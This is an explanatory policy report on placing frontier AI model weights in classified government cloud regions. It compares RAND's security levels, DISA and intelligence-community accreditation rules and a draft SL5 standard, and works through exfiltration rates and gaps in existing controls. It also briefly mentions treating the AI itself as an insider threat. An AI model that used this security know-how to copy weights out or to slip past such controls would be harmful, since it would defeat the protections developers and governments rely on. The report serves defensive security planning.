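# Using classified government cloud regions to secure frontier AI model weights

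## What classified cloud regions are and what high weight security requires

A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider runs in isolation from its public cloud, and that the US government has accredited for Secret or Top Secret work. Amazon opened the first one in 2014 for the intelligence agencies, and Microsoft and Google now sell similar services. The customers are government agencies, the armed forces and their contractors, but the regions could also be used by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which need to keep those systems away from foreign intelligence services. A developer could build its own secure facilities, which takes time, or place its models in regions that already hold state secrets. Whether using these regions would be quicker than building depends on what attacks they can withstand, how many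 AI chips they contain, who may work there and on what terms.

### Why one stolen copy is enough

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as a very large file, and whoever copies it can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else the developer owns. Training takes chips, data and research know-how, and the weights are the result. RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need the same resources to reproduce either model, but a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure of the model before training, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the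 cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it.

A thief who steals the weights also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy in someone else's data centre, and it cannot recall that copy. Model weights have already leaked. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral, and counted at least one of these leaks, perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a leading model of the day.

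Weights are only as safe as their least protected copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate method of attack and warns that such a copy defeats an otherwise comprehensive system. Developers have reasons to make several copies. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organisation's machines.

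Two features of model weights make them easier to protect. They take up terabytes, so they are hard to move out unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. And most people who use a model need only its answers, which an interface can provide without giving them the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords, through bribery and hardware tampering, to military takeover. The researchers sorted attackers into five grades of capability, estimated which grades could succeed with each method, and defined a security level to match each grade.

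| Level | Attacks the system should stop | RAND's examples of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists |
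| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND makes a more cautious claim about SL5, the top level, than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The same country may be behind both SL4 and SL5 attacks, depending on how badly it wants the target.

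At SL3, the developer has to start protecting the weights from its own staff. Under RAND's benchmark (its list of the minimum measures for a level), the company keeps the weights in central, restricted storage and lets employees reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive steps need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team, with access to the design and the code, tries to break in. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. A developer can do all of this in an ordinary commercial cloud.

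At SL4 the attacker may hold large numbers of zero-days, software flaws not yet known to the vendor. RAND therefore relies on hardware rather than software for protection at the critical points. One such measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. At ten kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about three years to get out. Another measure is confidential computing, in which the processor shields the weights even while the model is running. The SL4 benchmark also includes protection against eavesdropping on the equipment, four independent layers of security, and compliance with the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services for unclassified government work.

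SL5 adds isolation. The weights sit on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving customers, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. The hardware and software come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source, and engineers formally verify key hardware components, by mathematical proof. If something breaks, they leave it broken rather than plug in an outside device to find the fault. The number of independent layers rises to eight. SL5 adds more than a dozen items to the requirements of the lower levels, and one of them refers directly to government rules for classified information. It calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI).

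In mid-2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so developers would first have to create several of the measures on the list. The hardest problem was serving customers, and RAND called for more research on how a model could answer outside requests while its weights stayed under SL5 protection. It expected developers would probably need help from the national security community. A draft standard for SL5 has since appeared.

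RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. They also disagreed about whether limits on output speed work and whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. The SL4 and SL5 lists are best read as a considered compromise between these views. RAND offered them as a starting point, not a complete standard.

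### How a classified region differs from other clouds

In a public cloud, customers of every kind share the provider's machines over the internet, and software keeps each customer separate from the others. Providers also run unclassified regions for government customers. The best known is AWS GovCloud, run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWSInsider (2017) described it as a separate region for public sector customers, with a first site on the West Coast from 2011. Classified regions are much more isolated, and the defence department's rules give the clearest public account of the difference.

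The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out those rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information and the harm its loss would do. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity material. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 also covers unclassified national security systems. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for information classified up to Secret, the US classification for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. The guide does not cover Top Secret information, where the expected damage is "exceptionally grave", and DISA refers readers to the intelligence community for clouds at that level.

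DISA requires stricter separation at higher impact levels. At IL4, a provider may separate military data from other customers' data by software alone, if the software is strong enough. At IL5, the machines must be physically separate from those that serve customers outside the federal government. Some customers at both levels may connect over the internet. DISA counts the building as part of the separation only at IL6, where the provider must put the equipment in a facility approved for classified work. The storage, processing and management systems must also form their own closed environment. Customers connect through private links to SIPRNet, the defence department's Secret network, or through other approved circuits. Within the region, software is enough to separate one federal customer from another.

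DISA also allows only providers under contract to a federal department or agency to offer an IL6 cloud. It therefore does not regard the service as commercially available, though it expects the technology to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells to other customers. This similarity is much of the appeal for government customers, who get familiar tools in a separate environment. The typical customer is a military unit, an agency with a Secret network or a contractor that runs a Secret system for the department, though AWS has recently opened its Secret cloud to cleared organisations in industry.

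Classified regions also differ from the public cloud in who runs them. US citizens with security clearances support AWS's Top Secret cloud around the clock and operate Microsoft's Secret regions. In the public cloud, providers can use engineers anywhere in the world.

Providers and reporters often call these regions air-gapped. Strictly, an air-gapped system has no network connection to any outside network. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) explains the term more narrowly, as being shut off from the rest of the internet. The narrower definition fits better, because Azure Government Top Secret, which Microsoft describes as air-gapped, has a native connection to the government's classified networks so that people can use it from their desks. A classified region is cut off from the public internet but connected to classified networks and all the users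 and machines on them.

### What accreditation means

Before a region can hold classified material, a government official must decide that it is secure enough and accept the remaining risk. This is usually called authorisation for a computer system and accreditation for a building, but the two are much the same.

For military clouds, the decision has two stages. DISA first grants a provisional authorisation to an individual service, not to the company, and can later revoke it. An IL6 service must meet the FedRAMP High baseline, further controls for national security systems, and additional controls for classified information. An official of the military organisation that wants to use the service then accepts the risk of putting its information there. DISA calls the provisional authorisation an acknowledgement of risk, and states that it gives no warranty that its specified settings will make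 a system completely secure.

The intelligence agencies have their own rule for authorising systems, Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024 to replace one from 2015. Under it, an authorising official decides whether to "explicitly accept a defined level of risk" in running a given system in a given environment. The official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. A separate assessor, who may not make the decision, examines the system first. The official then weighs security against the needs of the mission, along with cost, schedule, performance and counterintelligence concerns, and can authorise the system, authorise it with conditions, or refuse.

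Two systems with the same authorisation may therefore carry different levels of remaining risk, since one official may have had a more urgent mission to weigh than another. ODNI tells agencies to accept only the minimum risk that the mission requires. If an official accepts a component with high or critical remaining risk in a system whose breach would do great harm, the official must notify the intelligence community's chief information officer. Agencies connect their systems and largely accept one another's assessments, so a risk that one of them accepts "is effectively accepted by all," in ODNI's words.

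ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets out ICD 705, a different directive that covers buildings. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that needs tighter handling than its classification alone requires, usually because it could expose a source or a method. Agencies must process, store, use and discuss all SCI inside an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets uniform physical and technical rules. The head of an agency, or a delegate, accredits each SCIF and can waive those rules for a documented mission need.

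A SCIF looks like an office with odd locks and heavy doors. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), written by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes it as different from an ordinary secure room mainly because it stops radio emissions from escaping. Builders have to take particular care with doorways, wiring, air conditioning and sprinklers, and the finished room works as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. It costs several times as much as normal office space. Many older rooms fall short of the current rules, and in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. ICD 705 also governs data centres' construction, physical security features and staff checks, according to the trade publication DCD.

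### The regions and their dates

Amazon was the only provider of classified cloud regions for several years. Its first Top Secret region grew out of a $600 million contract for the CIA's cloud (AIwire, 2017). AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* describes that region as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. A Secret region followed three years later, which Nextgov's *Amazon Web Services Announces Secret Cloud Region For CIA* (2017) described as essentially its own data centre. Amazon has since added a second region at each level, so that an agency can keep working if one site fails. Top Secret-West is more than 1,000 miles from the original complex in northern Virginia (Defense One). Secret-West is the newest of the four regions, and AWS (2025) announced that it is accredited under the intelligence community's directives and authorised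 at IL6. Amazon has also announced a 1.3-gigawatt expansion of its government regions.

According to Firstpost, Microsoft announced Azure Government Secret a month before Amazon's Secret region. The service reached IL6 only later, at about the time Microsoft added a third region. The three sites are more than 500 miles apart, and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists the service as rated high for both confidentiality and integrity. Microsoft also had the buildings accredited to ICD 705, the rule for SCIFs, although the service handles nothing above Secret. Microsoft first announced Azure Government Top Secret in December 2020, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft announces general availability of Azure Government Top Secret*, and Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) covered its opening the next summer. The Top Secret service has several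 regions, whose locations Microsoft has not disclosed.

Google Distributed Cloud is a disconnected private cloud that Google can install in many places, rather than a region in the usual sense. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* (Palmer, 2025) says it can run in Google's own data centres or at forward military locations. Palmer, a Google executive, adds that the company's Gemini models are available on it at both IL6 and Top Secret, so at least one frontier developer already runs some of its models in this kind of environment. Palmer's earlier post, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, covers the first approvals, which FedScoop also reported in *Google gets authorization to work with top-secret intelligence, defense data*.

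| Provider | Cloud | Level | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Top Secret-East | Top Secret | Opened 2014 | AWS |
| Amazon | Secret Region | Secret | Opened November 2017 | Nextgov |
| Amazon | Top Secret-West | Top Secret | Opened December 2021 | Defense One |
| Amazon | Secret-West | Secret | Opened 22 October 2025 | AWS |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret | Secret | Announced October 2017; IL6 in about March 2020 | Firstpost; Microsoft |
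| Microsoft | Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | Announced December 2020; open August 2021 | MSPoweruser; Redmondmag |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret, and Secret for intelligence work, April 2024; IL6 May 2025 | Palmer; Palmer |

All of these serve the US government. Google also aims to serve allied governments, and its *GDC air-gapped supportable standards* lists NATO's D48 alongside national schemes from Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. A system that meets a standard's technical requirements still needs the allied government's approval to run secret work. Under ODNI's ICD 503, US intelligence agencies must accept the authorisation decisions of their Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) for those countries' own systems, at equivalent classification levels, when the systems hold intelligence that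 the United States has supplied.

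## The main views on moving weights into classified regions

No one appears to have published a full case for or against moving a frontier developer's weights into a classified cloud region. The idea comes up in passing, in online discussion and in proposals about new secure data centres, clearances for AI staff and developers' safety promises. Four positions emerge from this material. Some people would trust the regions with weights because the government trusts them with its secrets. Others want facilities designed for frontier AI from the start. A third group would use the regions for a few jobs and leave the rest of a developer's work where it is. Finally, some people in the industry think that isolation strict enough to stop attacks by a leading state would, for now, slow a developer too much to be worthwhile.

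### Trusting the regions that already hold state secrets

The argument for using the regions is that the US government already keeps Secret and Top Secret information in them. Since weights are also files, servers and software that are safe enough for that information should be safe enough for a model.

By early 2026, the US government was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified information, presumably on special servers. In an online exchange at the time about whether any AI developer could withstand state-backed hackers, a commenter took this as a sign that strong protection was within reach, at least for a model that does not serve the general public.

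When AWS launched Bedrock, its service for running AI models from several companies, in its Top Secret cloud, the service included an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. That cloud has no link to the public internet, so a working copy of the weights must presumably be stored there.

Others in the exchange were not persuaded. One pointed out that foreign states have broken into classified networks before. Another thought that a Top Secret deployment was probably quite secure, but that the same weights were also stored in many commercial data centres, which have to be online to serve customers. A developer could remove those exposed copies only by giving up nearly all its income. The commenter accepted this for models on public sale, but argued that a developer could still do its most advanced AI research on protected servers. A sceptic answered that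 even this would take new infrastructure, and building it would halt frontier training for months, if not years.

The narrower claim is more interesting because developers' most valuable models may increasingly be the ones they don't sell. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes the world's best models as ones that companies have just finished training and have not disclosed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) share this expectation in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They name as a primary use a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect its models to earn their value more from internal research than from sales. An internal-only model needs no public interface, so the objection about commercial copies largely does not apply.

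The closest published argument to this view is about regulation rather than where weights are stored. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes sorting AI models by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, except perhaps for minimal public disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to be open about safety testing but keep weights and new algorithms secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, and the government would classify both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting, clearances and continuing security training. The risk thresholds would depend on factors such as a model's ability to plan strategically and act on its own.

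Arnold, a political scientist, holds this position even though he has written books on the harms of government secrecy. He compares the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, and thinks it is a mistake to ask a commercial firm to defend such a site alone against a determined state. He argues that the proposal is not radical, because the country already takes this degree of care over nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. He also wants the government to share the cost, so that security spending becomes a joint investment in the leading developers instead of a regulatory burden on them.

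He does not discuss cloud regions, so extending his proposal to them is an inference, though a short one. A classified region is already a data centre that the government has assessed for holding state secrets, with cleared staff to run it. He also writes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models are advancing over months. A developer that accepts both claims has reason to look first at existing secure data centres.

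Amazon makes much the same point in selling its classified clouds. It says the defence contractor Northrop Grumman would have needed months to procure hardware to run its first workload on its own premises, but could instead use the Secret region and pay as it went. Amazon also advertises a partnership that gives approved companies access to classified facilities, and through them to the Top Secret cloud, "in weeks rather than years." These are a seller's claims about defence work, and a frontier developer would probably want far more computing power than such customers do, but they show why people expect the regions to be the quicker route.

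The America First Policy Institute reports that in June 2026 the US government told its national security agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI from foreign theft. An agency that wanted to open a classified region to a developer could cite this instruction, though it does not require any agency to do so.

### Building facilities designed for frontier AI

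Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An offline vault might protect a model, but nobody could run it there, and commercial AI campuses cannot protect the models they run. A classified region might meet one of these two requirements without contradicting Nevo's claim.

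Nevo's remedy is a national programme lasting two to three years, with a highly secure AI data centre as one of its aims. The centre would come in three stages:

1. Government bodies, including the defence and energy departments, would carry out a feasibility study for an SL5 data centre. They would assess whether existing government and commercial facilities could be converted, and work out construction requirements, legal powers and ways of running the site.
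2. The defence or energy department would then back small pilot sites. These would support inference, the running of a finished model, but not pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Engineers would use the pilots to test individual security measures, train staff and solve design problems before anyone poured concrete for the large site. The pilots would meanwhile do sensitive work for government clients.
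3. Full-scale construction would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Developers, chip makers, cloud providers and specialist builders would all take part. The government would own the result, and public-private partnerships would run it, much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Besides the building, Nevo wants work on software, hardware and staff vetting, as well as quarterly attack exercises by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders, methods that commercial testers cannot fully imitate.

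Nevo doubts that companies will do this unaided, because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a hidden foreign backdoor, and loses ground if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which published Nevo's essay, calls this a market failure in its own proposal for special zones for AI data centres. It wants the federal government to work with industry on security while speeding up permits. Nevo's plan aims first to make SL5 available as an option. The government would pay to develop the tools now, and developers would not have to use all of them until a model made it necessary.

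Converting an existing site would be cheaper than any of this, but it may not be possible. Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that several teams have looked into it and tentatively concluded that no existing data centre can be brought up to the required standard. One reason is that electronic equipment gives off faint signals that an eavesdropper can use to work out what it is doing. A building that resists this must keep its servers well away from both the inner and the outer walls, which changes the footprint of the whole campus. Harris and Harris also worry about where parts come from. Some data centre components have no supplier outside China, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controller chips that manage servers even when the main machine is off.

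The finding about conversion is second-hand. Harris and Harris do not name the teams or the buildings they studied, and much of their own inquiry concerned commercial AI data centres. Builders of classified regions, by contrast, have had to consider stray signals for years. Nevo leaves the question open and wants the feasibility study to examine government facilities too. The argument from layout is therefore strong against ordinary AI campuses but unproven against classified regions.

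Harris and Harris also argue that, at any site, an enemy can undo perfect protection of the weights by wrecking the data centre. A developer in a race would have to carry on elsewhere, likely at a less secure commercial site from which the enemy could steal the weights. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike on a key component of a $2 billion data centre could cost less than $20,000. The site's own security lead estimated that it would take at least six months to get the facility running again. A developer in a race therefore has to protect its computing supply as well as its files, and a small secure site with no equally secure replacement would not be enough.

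Defenders of purpose-built sites can also cite gaps in existing security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys widely used standards, and its main finding is that none was designed for training frontier models. In an ordinary data centre, security teams concentrate on traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, at speeds that common inspection tools may not be able to follow. Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model that let engineers restart after a failure, and each one gives a thief a portable version of the weights to steal. The survey covers NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls on which the government's high-security baselines draw, so the criticism also applies to classified clouds. But the Foundation suggests adding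 AI-specific requirements to the existing standards rather than replacing them.

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares such a facility to Los Alamos, the secret town that the US government built in 1943 for its atomic bomb scientists, and concludes that weights would need a level of security never seen before. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the non-profit task force behind the SL5 standard, thinks that copying the government's own arrangements would fail. She argued in a talk (*Security*, 2025) that official clearances take too long, that many key researchers are not US citizens, that few key researchers would agree to move to the desert, and that rigid barriers between teams would reduce productivity too much. She advised adapting the government's existing arrangements where possible and building new ones elsewhere.

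The draft standard follows this advice. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the government's construction rules for SCIFs, but a company's own security chief, not a government official, would accredit the building. The company would also vet its own staff. The drafters' open questions include whether private vetting can be good enough against the attackers they have in mind.

Sharing a site with government work also creates risks. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, frontier AI development at the US national laboratories can create grey zones in the less restricted systems around the secure core. A spy who broke in to steal a company's AI secrets could also obtain nuclear-related ones. The laboratories are not cloud regions, and the risk there comes from the unclassified systems, but an agency that already keeps secrets in a classified region might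 object to sharing it with an AI developer for similar reasons.

The weakness of purpose-built sites is that they will probably not be ready if a model needs SL5 protection in 2027. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues stress that this depends on starting now, since nobody can add the building, the chips and the trained organisation at short notice.

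### Giving the regions a smaller job

This gap in time allows a position that no one has argued at length. The regions might be unfit for frontier training but good enough to store weights, run models for the government or take in a dangerous model at short notice. This idea applies what Nevo wants from pilot sites to existing sites.

Nevo's pilots would serve both as test beds and as "emergency" secure facilities for models whose need for protection becomes clear only after training. Such a need could plausibly arise, because developers can guess at a model's abilities during training but learn many of them by testing the finished model. If tests showed that a model was unexpectedly good at designing weapons, for example, the developer could move the weights to the secure site, destroy its other copies, and let a small group continue to study or use the model there.

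A region could fill this role sooner than a pilot that has yet to be built. Inference needs fewer chips than frontier training, and the region's operators already know how to run a model in isolation, since AWS does so with Claude. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar case for new buildings, judging purpose-built inference sites suitable for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The region would have to do much less than it would for a developer that moved all its research inside, but this doesn't show that an existing region is secure enough for a model that a leading state badly wants.

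Storage is the least demanding case. In a footnote to their argument about sabotage, Harris and Harris concede that it is "relatively easy to at least preserve a model's weights securely." They credit the surrounding point to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. If the United States and China were only trying to stop each other from building superintelligence, and neither was hurrying to build it, an attack on a data centre might interrupt the use of a model without destroying or exposing it. The owner could store the weights securely and wait. A stored model is of little use in a race, because the owner cannot wait.

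A refuge also cannot protect weights that were stolen before they were moved there. By the time a developer discovers that a model is dangerous, the weights have spent weeks or months on ordinary machines, and staff may have copied them for testing. The refuge would work best for a developer that already had strong security and wanted to raise it further, and that had agreed the terms of entry before the emergency. Without such an agreement, the developer would have to negotiate contracts and staff access while the weights remained on ordinary machines.

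### Putting speed before strict isolation

The fullest argument against strict isolation comes from inside Anthropic. Earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stronger security to more capable models, and many readers took this as a promise to stop development if security fell behind. Anthropic dropped the implied promise in February 2026. One of the people who worked on the revision defended it in a personal capacity, and much of the defence concerned state-backed theft.

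Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state programmes. The defender of the change thought the company could get that protection in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of its other aims that the effect would be much the same, for instance by offering its models only in very limited settings. The defender argued that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, stopping them would take extreme measures that a company could not adopt in the near term while still developing AI quickly, and cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

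The defender argues against accepting the delay because some competitors are close behind and would see a pause by Anthropic as an opening. The company would lose its position, and the world would get the same dangerous models from someone else. Anthropic had also put much effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and the defender came to doubt whether that was always a better use of staff time than a broader defence against more common threats. Unreachable targets are also harmful because, if admitting that a model is dangerous would force the company to halt, its staff come under pressure to find that the model is not dangerous.

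All this concerns a developer's own systems, so applying it to classified regions is an inference. A classified region would already provide some of the isolation, which weakens the complaint about how long it takes to build. Working in isolation would still hinder research every day. Thiergart describes the same difficulty when she discusses clearances, foreign staff and separated teams, although she concludes that the industry needs better-adapted security and should hurry to build it.

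The author says the argument applies only to a company acting alone in present conditions. A future AI system might greatly speed up security work, and a rule that bound every developer would remove the fear of losing to a less careful rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, leaves room for such a rule, with one part for recommendations to the whole industry and another for the company's own safety roadmap.

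This position is close to Nevo's on the effects of competition. Both start from the observation that a developer that is alone in paying for strong security will fall behind. Nevo concludes that the government should pay, and that having SL5 ready need not slow developers until it is switched on. The Anthropic employee concludes that a company should set security goals that are hard but within reach. The two views are compatible until a model needs SL5, when someone has to accept slower development.

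The size of the loss is uncertain. One software engineer with about six years' experience on an air-gapped military network has argued online that working this way is annoying but entirely possible. The engineer wants developers to start early, while they still have time to experiment with problems such as working from home. Others reply that programmers now rely on many outside AI tools, and that a company would need a separate deal and extra computing power to bring each one inside. An AI developer could at least use its own models there.

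### Five questions that divide the views

1. Can the controls in an accredited region stop a top-priority operation by a leading state? People who would move weights there infer that they can from the government's willingness to use the regions for its own secrets. Nevo denies that any existing facility combines such a defence with full use of a frontier model.
2. Do the regions have enough AI chips, and at what price? Storing weights takes almost none. Running a model for government users takes more, and moving frontier research inside would take a very large supply, with secure capacity in reserve if sabotage is a serious threat.
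3. Can a developer get in, and can its researchers work well once they are there? Amazon promises some companies access in weeks. Thiergart and the Anthropic employee both expect that government-style isolation would cost a fast-moving company dearly.
4. Which copies of a model would the move protect? The case for the regions is much better for a model that stays inside the company than for one that also runs in commercial data centres, and a late move does nothing about a copy stolen during training.
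5. What control would the government gain over the model? Arnold would make the most dangerous models state secrets, and Nevo would have the government own the buildings. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company would accredit its own site and decide for itself whom to trust inside it.

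## How accredited controls compare with SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues are the two published lists of protections for model weights, and comparing classified regions' rules with them is one way to judge whether the regions could protect weights. The rules do well on buildings, staff vetting and separation from the internet. They do less well on controls inside the regions, where software, chips and administrators can all reach the weights.

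### What IL6 contains

The defence department assembled IL6 from existing sets of rules. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls for frontier AI development, names four of them:

1. FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for unclassified cloud services.
2. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems that tells agencies how to rate such a system and which controls to choose for it.
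3. The Classified Information Overlay, which adjusts that choice for systems holding classified information.
4. FedRAMP+, the defence department's own additions for cloud providers.

Where two of these disagree, the later one takes precedence.

IL6 is based on the federal control catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, and many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The control on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which ones. A cloud provider could comply by requiring two people to change an encryption key, yet still let a single administrator copy a file of several terabytes. A region's compliance with a control is therefore weak evidence that model weights are protected, unless one also knows how the provider filled in the blanks.

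Much of the draft SL5 standard fills in those blanks for an AI developer. Thiergart and colleagues start from IL6, select some controls differently and add new ones. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves a full mapping from IL6 to SL5 for later versions. The catalogue also has optional sets of controls for developers who make more pessimistic assumptions, for instance that the AI itself is an insider threat or that they can't trust the construction firm.

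Without that mapping, any comparison relies partly on inference. In the table, "carried over" means an accredited region should already have the protection, and "partly met" means the region has some of the protection. "Missing" means the requirement conflicts with the region's ordinary service, or no product on the market meets it. "Unclear" means the answer depends on how the provider built and runs the region, much of which is secret.

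| | Secret region | Top Secret region | SL4 benchmark | SL5 benchmark | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No internet link: carried over. No link to other networks: missing. Cap on output: missing | Same as Secret | Weights on separate equipment with few, managed links; hardware cap on output | Completely isolated network, except to serve users | Air gap around the whole network; second boundary and output cap around the weights |
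| Building | Approved, guarded site: carried over. SCIF construction: partly met. Separate room: unclear | SCIF construction: carried over. Separate room, shielded racks: unclear | Separate room for the developer's machines; simple protection against eavesdropping | Protection equivalent to TS/SCI; several armed guards | Selected SCIF rules; shielded racks |
| Staff | Vetting: carried over. Two-person rule: unclear | Same as Secret | Insider programme like the one for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works on the system alone | Five grades of private vetting; two people always present |
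| Hardware | Chips that shut out their host: missing. Audited hardware: unclear | Same as Secret | Confidential computing when available; audited hardware | Mathematical proof that key parts work correctly | Chips that shut out their host, resist tampering and run only signed code |
| Supply chain | Supplier checks: partly met. Only highly trusted sources: unclear | Same as Secret | Reviewed software with a traceable build process | Software and hardware made in-house or vouched for by a highly reliable source | Continuous supplier checks; tests on sample chips |

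### Confining the weights to one enclave

Under the draft standard, a developer's whole SL5 network is cut off from outside networks. It can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if encrypted lines join them. Within it, the developer sets up a weight enclave, an isolated subnetwork for the protected weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings happen there. Experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

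Each enclave has to stay in one facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but can't connect them directly by network and must move anything large between them on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training a model across several sites. They suggest one speculative workaround, a form of training in which staff carry storage media between sites once a day.

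In classified clouds, by contrast, a customer who wants protection against the failure of one site keeps data in a second region. A developer could place an enclave in a single region, but it would have to give up copying the weights between regions over the network.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft also requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, one that would still hold if an attacker had taken over the software without being noticed.

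The weights of a model with two trillion one-byte parameters fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for a data centre link, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the limit on outbound data. They want developers to choose one based on the size of the model and the expected attacker, and they list the threshold as an open question. For SL4, RAND suggests, as an example, that the data leaving over all connections in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For SL5, it allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by any route, including disks and paper.

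However, a thief may not need the full file. RAND warns that a compressed copy with four bits per parameter can still perform well, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume an effective size no more than a tenth of the real size, or 200 gigabytes for the example model.

| Outbound limit | Time to remove 2 terabytes | Time to remove 200 gigabytes |
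|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| SL5 benchmark: 50 gigabytes a month | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| SL4 benchmark: 5% of 2 terabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |

For this model, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit because it is a fixed monthly amount rather than a share of the weights. An SL5 system must also meet the SL4 requirements, so the tighter SL4 limit still applies to its network connections. The SL5 limit is stricter only for weights above 12 terabytes.

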